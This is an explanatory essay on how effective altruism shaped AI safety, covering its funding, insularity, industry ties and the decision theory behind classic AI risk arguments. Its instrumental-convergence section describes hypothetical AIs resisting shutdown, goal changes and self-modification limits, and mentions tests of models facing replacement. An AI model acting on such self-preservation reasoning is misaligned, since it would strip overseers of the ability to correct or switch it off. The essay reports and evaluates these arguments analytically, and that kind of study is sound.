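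Each site strengthens the others. Forecasts of early AGI make safety careers look more urgent, and people who take up those careers write papers and enter competitions, then carry the ideas into companies, universities and government. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and could become a monoculture, in which everyone makes the same mistakes.

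Researchers who start with the grants of an effective altruist's fund will mostly find people whom effective altruists wanted to fund. They would probably miss a specialist in pedestrian detection at a carmaker, though many of the papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted are closer to that kind of work. So the study is better evidence about one influential community than about everyone who works on safe AI. Even within that community, Ahmed found that most of her interviewees were earnest and that some weren't effective altruists or longtermists.

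Ahmed has since become more concerned about the community's influence. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She also objects to charities paying for journalists' jobs in major newsrooms, because some journalists arrive with the field's assumptions.

### Funders and recruits

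Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up, now calls itself Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* names it as the largest funder of AI safety work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published soon after the change of name, it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on "navigating transformative AI". (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

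Transformer observes that effective altruists do only a small part of the work on global health but dominate AI safety, partly because they started early and partly because US government agencies have little interest in alignment research. It doesn't give a percentage, and any percentage would leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

The share of effective altruists' giving that goes to AI safety is easier to estimate. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile article, counts $1.25 billion in grants from six funders aligned with effective altruism in 2025. Coefficient Giving's AI grants, at roughly $100 million a year, are about 8% of that total. The true share for AI is probably higher, since the other five funders may support it too, but it still seems much smaller than the share of AI safety funding that comes from effective altruists.

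Some of the money pays for finding and training more people. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand by 2025. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a particular training programme, event or similar project as one of the main reasons they had chosen it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has seven staff, has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now have full-time jobs in AI safety. BlueDot and 80,000 Hours probably define a job in AI safety differently, because BlueDot's count of former students is almost as large as 80,000 Hours' estimate for the entire field.

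Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for increasingly giving its money to other effective altruists. 80,000 Hours would call much of this field-building, and argues that an hour spent helping someone enter the field can produce many hours of research. Both descriptions could fit a fellowship for young alignment researchers, which is a sensible way to build a small field but also pays people who already agree with the funder.

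The movement draws on a narrow group. Forlini reports that 68.8% of respondents to its 2024 survey were male, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32.4. Taillandier and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which more than 90% had a degree and a fifth had attended one of the world's top 20 universities. AI safety researchers may differ from the effective altruists who answered these surveys. But the figures may help explain why the movement is easy to caricature as an elite, and why the Trump administration finds it a convenient opponent.

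### What these origins explain

Effective altruism explains a good deal about how AI safety developed. People who ranked problems by scale were likely to start with superintelligence instead of biased hiring software. Many people build careers in the field through fellowships and job boards because charities set those up before universities offered courses. Researchers wrote for forums partly because, as Krueger told Transformer, most academics used to regard them as "very fringe".

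Their claims can still be true, because whether a model would resist being switched off depends on the model, not on why someone studies it. Norbert Wiener warned about machines with badly chosen goals half a century before anyone called themselves an effective altruist.

The field's origins make agreement among AI safety researchers weaker evidence. If fifty of them think a catastrophe is likely, but they read the same books, went through the same fellowships and chose the job because they were already worried, their agreement counts for much less than fifty independent opinions. The same caution applies to academics who used to ignore the subject. The professor who expected to lose his funding had a reason to stay away that was unrelated to the size of the risk.

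### Is the field too closed?

Transformer's article makes the fullest case that AI safety is too insular. Many researchers live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where their colleagues, friends, partners and funders often belong to the same circle. Even professional alignment researchers have to win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. Krueger reported in 2023 that one reason non-academic researchers gave him for not publishing in the usual places was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

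This has probably affected the research. The field recently rushed into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers. Language-processing researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing methods. Another group compared work on scheming models to attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which scientists who hoped for a result read too much into what they saw.

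Researchers defend the closed circle mainly on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time newer models are out. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and one big conference has condemned reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviews. Most machine-learning researchers, not just those in AI safety, now put their papers online before anyone has reviewed them.

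That is a good defence of publishing fast, but it doesn't explain why the readers should be the author's friends. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials publicly, document their work and disclose the results of attempts to break it. Outsiders could then challenge a claim without knowing anyone involved. The code would be hard to follow inside companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release and commented mostly on how the results would look.

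Insularity also hurts the field politically. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, 2026) argues that a technical community focused on existential risk issued its warnings before building a coalition broad enough to turn people's fear into political action.

### Closeness to AI companies

Some critics take the danger from AI seriously but think effective altruists are the wrong people to deal with it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and calls on "humanists" to take the lead.

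The article came out on 19 November, the day Anthropic went public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Shultz (2026) complains in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the listing also turned employees who are effective altruists, or sympathetic to them, into millionaires and billionaires.

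If much of this money goes to AI safety groups, some of them will depend on Anthropic's share price while they judge whether Anthropic is dangerous. This can matter even if everyone acts in good faith, because a group considering whether to call for a halt to frontier training would know that a halt could shrink its budget the next year. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares early and letting people with no stake in the company choose the grants.

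People also move between the funders and the companies. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead the team investigating how much was at stake in AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. People usually defend such moves by arguing that somebody will do this work, and it had better be somebody who worries about the risks. Researchers also often want access to the newest models, which outsiders may not get.

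How convincing this is depends on what the field is for. If AI companies can build very powerful systems safely, having careful people inside them is an advantage. If the right policy is to stop these companies, as the title of Williams's article implies, a movement whose members work at them and own their shares is badly placed to demand that.

### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the method

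Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many friends in the movement, has a more philosophical complaint. In *EA Safety* (2026), he uses "EA formation" for the whole network of effective altruists, rationalists, AI safety researchers and parts of the AI industry. He thinks most of its aims are good, but that its members, while good at expressing uncertainty within a model, are bad at doubting the model itself.

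The illustrative grant shows what he means. Its donor might spend weeks on whether the probability is one in a million or one in 100 million without ever asking whether multiplying lives by tiny probabilities is a sensible way to decide. A precise probability can look modest even if the person giving it has never questioned what counts as valuable or who should set the priorities.

The interviews by Taillandier and colleagues partly contradict Rao. One effective altruist said that with a longtermist view, expected values were "kind of like magic numbers". The researcher who described how future welfare had outweighed malaria hoped that this wasn't "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". So at least some members doubt the method as well as the numbers. But effective altruists who assessed lab-grown meat showed the habit Rao describes. They called their own calculations too speculative but didn't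 question the three criteria.

Donors have to choose somehow, and one who refuses to calculate is still ranking causes, just less openly. But a donor who doubts the whole method could divide the money among people with different moral views and kinds of knowledge instead of giving it all to the top-ranked cause. That would be closer to the pluralism Rao wants.

### The loudest members

Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has been involved in effective altruism since 2017, thinks outsiders judge the movement by the wrong people. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026), she points out that charities recommended by GiveWell have saved about 340,000 lives, most of them young children. Most people she knows in AI safety focus on issues such as computer chips, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. She thinks those who give AI a better than even chance of wiping out humanity are a loud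 minority. MacAskill, a founder of the movement, was disappointed by the arguments of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book best known for that view.

Olvera also suspects that many in this minority privately believe the risk is smaller than they say and exaggerate their certainty to make people act. She bases this serious accusation on conversations, and her picture of the majority likewise comes from her own circle, not a survey.

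Other observers see AI as the movement's central concern and its charities as the public face. On the podcast, Ahmed recommends the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes "public EA", with its widely acceptable causes such as animal welfare, from "core EA", which is more concerned with AI and transhumanism.

Each account is partly right. Going by the rough figures above, most of the movement's grants still seem to go to causes other than AI, as Olvera would expect. But a researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues that the movement's leaders had become more interested in existential risk than many ordinary members were. Olvera also defines her minority narrowly, since someone can put the risk of extinction at 5%, well below her threshold, and still think preventing it should come first.

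### Leaving the movement but staying in the field

Olvera thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement. It has its own training programmes, and many of its newcomers care about AI but have no particular interest in effective altruism. Some would also rather not be labelled "AI safety".

Other people have dropped the name of effective altruism without changing their work. Pirate Wires says that scandals, above all Bankman-Fried's downfall, led many to renounce the movement but keep its ideas. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now denies any link with the movement, although many consider him a key figure in its early days. This reluctance predates the scandals. Ahmed remembers people in 2019 who wore the movement's merchandise but told her they didn't really identify as effective altruists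 and just liked the community.

When someone leaves effective altruism, outsiders find it hard to tell whether their views have changed or only their label. The person may have stopped believing in longtermism, may never have believed in it, or may just want a meeting with a politician who dislikes effective altruists. Critics tend to assume the last reason.

People who leave the movement may also stop comparing AI safety with other causes, which was how many of them came to it. MacAskill still makes the comparison in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He argues that AI safety now has a much stronger supply of recruits than other work on preparing for AGI, and that some technical safety jobs start at around $1 million a year, including shares. Ahmed, who is far less sympathetic to the field, agrees that it is no longer neglected. If the field's budget grows from $20 million to $200 million,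 an extra $10 million increases it by 5% instead of 50%. By the movement's formula, that money then does a tenth as much good, unless the risk has grown or become easier to reduce.

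## Decision theory and the field's reputation for philosophy

Effective altruists use expected value to decide which problems to fund. Early writers on AI risk used a related concept, expected utility, to predict what a superintelligent machine would do. Expected utility comes from decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given one's beliefs and preferences. Much of AI safety's reputation for philosophy comes from this work, although only a small part of the field now does it.

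### Expected utility

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The expected utility of an action $a$ works like the expected value of a grant, with the utility $U(o)$ of each possible outcome $o$ in place of lives saved, and $P(o \mid a)$ as the probability of that outcome given the action:

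$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest total.

Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) has an example with fruit. Suppose you value an orange as much as two apples, and a plum as much as half an apple. Somebody offers to take one of your apples and toss a coin, then give you an orange for heads or three plums for tails. Measured in apples, the gamble is worth

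$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5 = 1.75$$

so you should accept. The theory doesn't tell you to like oranges. It also doesn't require you to do the sum in your head, as long as your choices fit some consistent set of numbers.

The people who applied this theory to AI in the 2000s had no advanced systems to study and couldn't know how engineers would build one, so they wanted predictions that would hold for almost any design. They reasoned that a very capable system would not keep making choices that defeated its own aims, and that any agent that avoids such choices must behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

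### The money pump

In the simplest argument for this, Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to get a slice of mushroom.

1. You offer to replace the mushroom slice with pineapple for a penny. He prefers pineapple, so he pays.
2. You offer to replace the pineapple with onion for nothing. He prefers onion, so he accepts.
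3. You offer to replace the onion with mushroom for nothing. He prefers mushroom, so he accepts again.

He now has the slice he started with and one penny less. You could repeat the trick until he ran out of pennies, which is why philosophers call it a money pump. His strategy was "dominated", meaning that another strategy, keeping his slice and his penny, was better in some way he cares about and worse in none. In the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's version, somebody with circular preferences about three Californian cities wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

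Similar arguments aim to show that an agent's trade-offs have to be consistent too. Robert, a hospital administrator in Yudkowsky's essay, wants only to save as many lives as he can. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three people. A liver transplant costs $1 million and will save one. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save two more people and have $900,000 left over by buying the machine instead. To avoid mistakes like this, he has to choose as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if the idea disgusts him.

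Yudkowsky admits that perfect consistency is usually impossible, because checking every possible plan takes too much computation. He adds that if a machine is much cleverer than we are, we probably won't be able to spot its remaining mistakes, so it would still look consistent to us.

### From consistent choices to resisting shutdown

The argument then moves from pizza to superintelligence. The philosopher who posts online as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets it out roughly like this:

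1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, it will be liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Many writers added the idea that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Bostrom named this idea "instrumental convergence" in 2012.

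Suppose a system's only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. It expects to deliver a million if it keeps running and hardly any if its operators switch it off tomorrow, so staying on has the higher expected utility. If the operators plan to change its goal to delivering letters, it has a reason to stop them, because it would then deliver fewer parcels. More vans, money and computers would also help it deliver parcels. A system with the goal of proving theorems or making paperclips would have much the same reasons.

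Omohundro made these predictions early. A summary of his work by his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), said that almost all such systems would acquire resources, protect their goals from modification and try to avoid harm to themselves. He also expected them to improve themselves, and doubted that designers could prevent it. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he considered giving a system a kind of revulsion to changing its own code, but thought it might build other agents to run the modified calculations for it.

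The argument doesn't depend on the system being malicious or conscious, which is a large part of its appeal. But a reason to do something doesn't make it the best choice overall. The parcel system might do better by obeying its operators if they would probably catch it resisting. A system whose only goal was to finish one short calculation would gain little from running for another year.

### Do the theorems show this?

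Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove the first step of the argument. EJT looked up the theorems they cited and concluded that none of them proves it.

The best known comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's choices between gambles can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences obey four rules:

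- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of C is mixed into both.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

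The theorem doesn't involve money pumps or exploitation. Other theorems on the usual list do, but they are limited in other ways. Some constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Another, the complete class theorem, applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

EJT thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so you have what EJT calls a "preferential gap", and your preferences are incomplete.

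EJT argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being exploited if it never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose you start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves you a dollar worse off. Your preferences didn't force you to make both swaps, and the rule would have forbidden the second because you had already turned down the egg with the dollar.

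One reader replied that this was a quarrel about words, because the theorems are plainly relevant to coherence. The reader challenged EJT to describe a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't behave foolishly. The reader also said it would be easy to imagine a very powerful AI that broke one of the rules only in a trivial case that never came up. EJT answered that this missed the point, because no theorem shows that every agent that can't be represented as a maximiser can be exploited in even one situation.

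EJT seems to be right about what the theorems prove, and the reader is right that this makes AI only a little less worrying. A system that couldn't choose between some pairs of options might still try to acquire a lot of computers.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that maximising utility does not imply pursuing goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his objection in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser of expected utility if histories in which it twitches exactly as it does have a utility of 1 and all others have a utility of 0. Saying that an AI will maximise expected utility therefore predicts very little without specifying what it values.

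The commenter accepts this logic but argues that Shah overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) agrees in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is one. Roughly, a system that notices that its inconsistent choices leave it worse off has a reason to correct them, and the corrections push it towards consistently pursuing particular outcomes. This claim describes a tendency, so it is weaker than a theorem but harder to refute with a counterexample like the twitching robot.

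Training gives a more direct reason to expect models to have goals. Companies reward models for results, such as code that passes its tests, and a model that kept undoing its own work would score badly. This good argument depends on how companies train their models rather than on the mathematics of preference, so researchers need experiments to find out how far real models seek resources or resist shutdown.

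### Newcomb's problem

The expected utility formula is also ambiguous. It uses the probability of each outcome given an action, and philosophers disagree about what "given" means when an action is evidence of something it doesn't cause.

Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it with two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted your choice. She put the million in box B if she predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has now gone away, and nothing you do will change the contents.

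| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory says to choose the action that would be the best news about the world. If you take only box B, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled it. Treating dollars as utility, one box is worth

$$0.99 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times \$0 = \$990{,}000$$

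and two boxes are worth

$$0.01 \times \$1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times \$1{,}000 = \$11{,}000$$

So you should take one box.

In causal decision theory, only the effects of your action count. Let $p$ be the probability that box B is full. Your choice can no longer affect whether it is. Taking only box B has an expected value of $p \times \$1{,}000{,}000$, and taking both boxes has an expected value of $p \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + \$1{,}000$. Taking both is therefore worth $\$1{,}000$ more, whatever $p$ is.

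The arithmetic is correct in each case, so more arithmetic won't settle the disagreement. With these prizes, evidential reasoning favours taking only one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Evidential reasoning looks attractive in Newcomb's problem, because people who take only one box usually end up rich, but another imaginary case makes it look silly. In that case, a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, since abstaining won't remove the lesion. But smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so under the standard evidential theory she should abstain.

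### Programs that others can copy and predict

Most people will never meet a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem, but a computer program might, because its developers can copy it, read its code and run it to see what it does. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) used this to explain why MIRI studied such puzzles.

Soares and Fallenstein considered two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A program that reasons causally will defect, because that gains it a point whatever the other does. Since the programs are identical, both defect and get 1 point instead of 2. Soares and Fallenstein thought a similar problem could arise without a perfect copy, between an AI and programmers who predicted its choices with 90% accuracy.

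LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) studied a situation that is possible for software but not for people, in which two programs can read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate.

Predictability can also cost an AI money. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an AI that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly from its code, finds out whether there is a scandal. He then asks the AI for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse.

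An AI that uses evidential reasoning pays when it gets the message, because paying would be good news about the scandal. The researcher can therefore collect $100 million whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Including the scandals, which the payments do nothing to prevent, the AI loses on average

$$0.996 \times \$100\text{m} + 0.004 \times \$150\text{m} = \$100.2\text{m}$$

An AI that always refused would lose only $0.6 million on average.

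Causal reasoning handles this case well but fails in another, where the researcher plants a virus that will cost both him and the AI at least $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. Once the virus is in place, paying is cheaper, so a causal reasoner pays. The researcher can predict this, and he is so cautious that he would not have planted the virus if he had expected the AI to refuse.

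Soares and Fallenstein didn't think testing could replace a theory of good decisions. They cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit but instead turned tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A superintelligence might likewise face situations its programmers had never imagined. They knew nobody could run their ideal decision procedure on a computer, but they wanted it as a description of what a good decision is, so that engineers would know what they were trying to approximate.

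This was a reasonable hope if engineers were going to design an AI's decision-making by hand. Today's most capable models are neural networks that learn how to act from training, and nobody writes a decision rule into them. But developers do run copies of these models in safety tests to predict their behaviour. If a model suspects that it is being tested and that its answer will determine how the developer uses other copies of it, its situation is a bit like Newcomb's problem.

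### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but still recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* summarises their answer, functional decision theory, as choosing whichever output of your decision algorithm has "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm".

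They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Similarly, an accurate predictor has something like a copy of your reasoning in her head. If your reasoning leads you to take one box, hers probably led her to fill box B. The lesion doesn't contain a copy of anyone's reasoning, so the theory recommends smoking, as causal decision theory does. It also recommends cooperating with an identical twin and refusing to pay the blackmailer who has the virus.

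Functional decision theory eventually reached a leading philosophy journal when *The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the longer 2017 paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Schwarz imagines a case in which you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. He thinks you should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls such advice "insane", since you are already being blackmailed. He admits that this won't persuade anyone who doesn't share his judgement.

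Schwarz also questions whether followers of the theory do better. They face less blackmail, but when they are blackmailed, they do worse than people who pay. If the aim is to build an agent that nobody blackmails, he would keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, and if its enemies know this, they will leave it alone.

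His more technical complaint is that the theory requires an agent to imagine something impossible, namely that a fixed mathematical function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. That is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it isn't clear what the agent should conclude about the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an open problem, but critics think there is no usable theory until somebody solves it.

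MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, is another critic, which shows that the movement and MIRI don't always agree. His paper *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a choice between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb on the left because she predicted that you would choose the right. You can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice won't affect anyone else.

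In William MacAskill's Bomb thought experiment, functional decision theory recommends taking a box that you know contains a live bomb, even though you could pay $100 to take an empty one. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory should recommend the option with the better outcome when you know for certain what each option leads to.

A defender would look at the whole policy instead of this one choice. If you are the sort of person who takes the left box, the predictor almost always leaves it empty and you save $100. You burn only if she makes a mistake. Even if you valued your life at $10 trillion, a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of losing it would cost

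$$10^{13} \times 10^{-24} = \$10^{-11}$$

which is far less than a cent. The policy is a bargain, but the act is suicide. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions.

MacAskill has another objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about bombs. A predictor may not need to copy your reasoning. She might know only where you come from, and predict from the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Functional decision theory would then seem to treat her prediction like the lesion and recommend taking both boxes, although she might be just as accurate as a predictor who copied your reasoning. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm something runs. If a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer, it might be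 doing different sums, or its makers might use the sign to mean "plus".

These objections have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Someone can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and still worry that a model will learn the wrong goal.

### Thought experiments and probabilities of doom

Researchers still reason through imaginary cases, even though interest in any particular decision theory has faded. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains a problem in the theory of agents through two characters. Alexei treats the universe as something outside him that he can poke to see what happens. Emmy is part of her universe, so her choice is another fact about it. The example clearly explains that a real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to change, but it probably doesn't look like safety research to someone who tests brakes for a living.

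Work on decision theory risks making AI safety look too philosophical to engineers and not rigorous enough to philosophers. In a hostile post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog writes that many analytic philosophers sympathise with rationalists, the community around LessWrong that tries to form beliefs more rationally, but nearly all complain about their philosophical errors, "especially when it comes to decision theory".

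Insiders sometimes made this worse. In a dialogue quoted by EJT, Yudkowsky said that people would need "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe" to understand utility as he does. He may be right that some ideas take practice, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they have failed to understand an argument or found a mistake in it.

Decision theory also encouraged people to put numbers on their beliefs. The best-known example is "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. A money-pump argument supports treating beliefs as probabilities. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. If she pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for one worth $1 on tails, she spends $1.30 on tickets that together pay $1 whichever way the coin lands.

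Decision theory's coherence arguments show that a person's probabilities for the possible outcomes should add up to 100%, but not what each probability should be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it close to zero. Both men could be coherent. Unlike an engineer's failure rate for a valve, neither figure comes from a record of past cases.

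Giving a probability is more informative than saying you are "quite worried", because two people can at least find out that they disagree. But the numbers often aren't comparable. One person may mean extinction this century, another may mean any permanent loss of human control, and a third may mean the risk if companies build superintelligence without new safeguards. Field also cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but "catastrophic" has no single meaning either.

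### What 111 experts knew about the vocabulary

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He got 111 responses, or about 10%. Most respondents were academics, and some worked in industry. About 9% were AI safety researchers, mainly from a Cambridge fellowship that Field had joined.

Respondents were asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the safety terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", is the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed.

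| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract says that only 21% had heard of it. Respondents were also unfamiliar with some jargon from outside safety. About 41% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a specialised topic in machine learning, and the safety researchers were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms than other respondents.

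People who knew the safety terms were somewhat more worried. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. There was a weak negative correlation (−0.23) between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, with one accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

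Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which could equally explain the correlation between familiarity and worry. The few safety researchers in the survey could also account for part of it, as they knew the terms and were much more worried than the other respondents. Field had each respondent read one of four passages about AI, chosen at random, and their views hardly changed. One short passage teaches little, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

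Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with the idea behind it, that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The vocabulary probably puts off some people who would agree with the claim in plain English. Field cites interviews with about 100 AI researchers that suggest the same thing, since the researchers preferred more technical and less philosophical material by people in their own field.

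The survey had no questions about expected utility or Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't measure how many AI experts know the decision theory behind these ideas. Field connects his results to a distinction made by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Steinhardt's "engineering approach" starts from problems in existing systems that may get worse. His "philosophy approach" starts from the limit of very advanced systems and allows thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones.

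### How little of the field is decision theory

Decision theory was always only one part of AI safety, even at MIRI. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* sets out the institute's technical agenda, which had separate parts on reliable agents, tolerance of errors and how to specify values. Decision theory was one of four topics in the part on reliable agents.

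Decision theory makes up an even smaller share of published research. The papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classed as philosophy or grouped with existential risk made up at most 9% of their collection, and the share about decision theory was presumably much smaller. However, their search missed the web forums where most work on decision theory appeared.

MIRI also changed its priorities in January 2024, when it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience that argues against building superintelligence.

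Language models gave researchers something to experiment on. In 2008, Omohundro could only argue about what an advanced system would do if someone tried to change its goals. Researchers can now put a model in a simulated office, tell it that it will be replaced, and record its response. Most technical safety work today consists of tests like this, work on training methods, and studies of models' internal workings. Researchers can do all of it without taking a position on problems in decision theory such as Newcomb's problem.

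## The dispute with AI ethics

Many researchers in AI ethics object to AI safety on moral grounds, because they think it draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms, such as job applicants whom a biased program rejects. Safety researchers often reply that these harms and the ones they study both deserve work, and that neither takes much from the other. For years both sides mostly asserted their claims, but there is now some evidence.

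### From Gebru's essay to "TESCREAL"

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the best-known version of the complaint in WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about bias in large language models. TIME reports that she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

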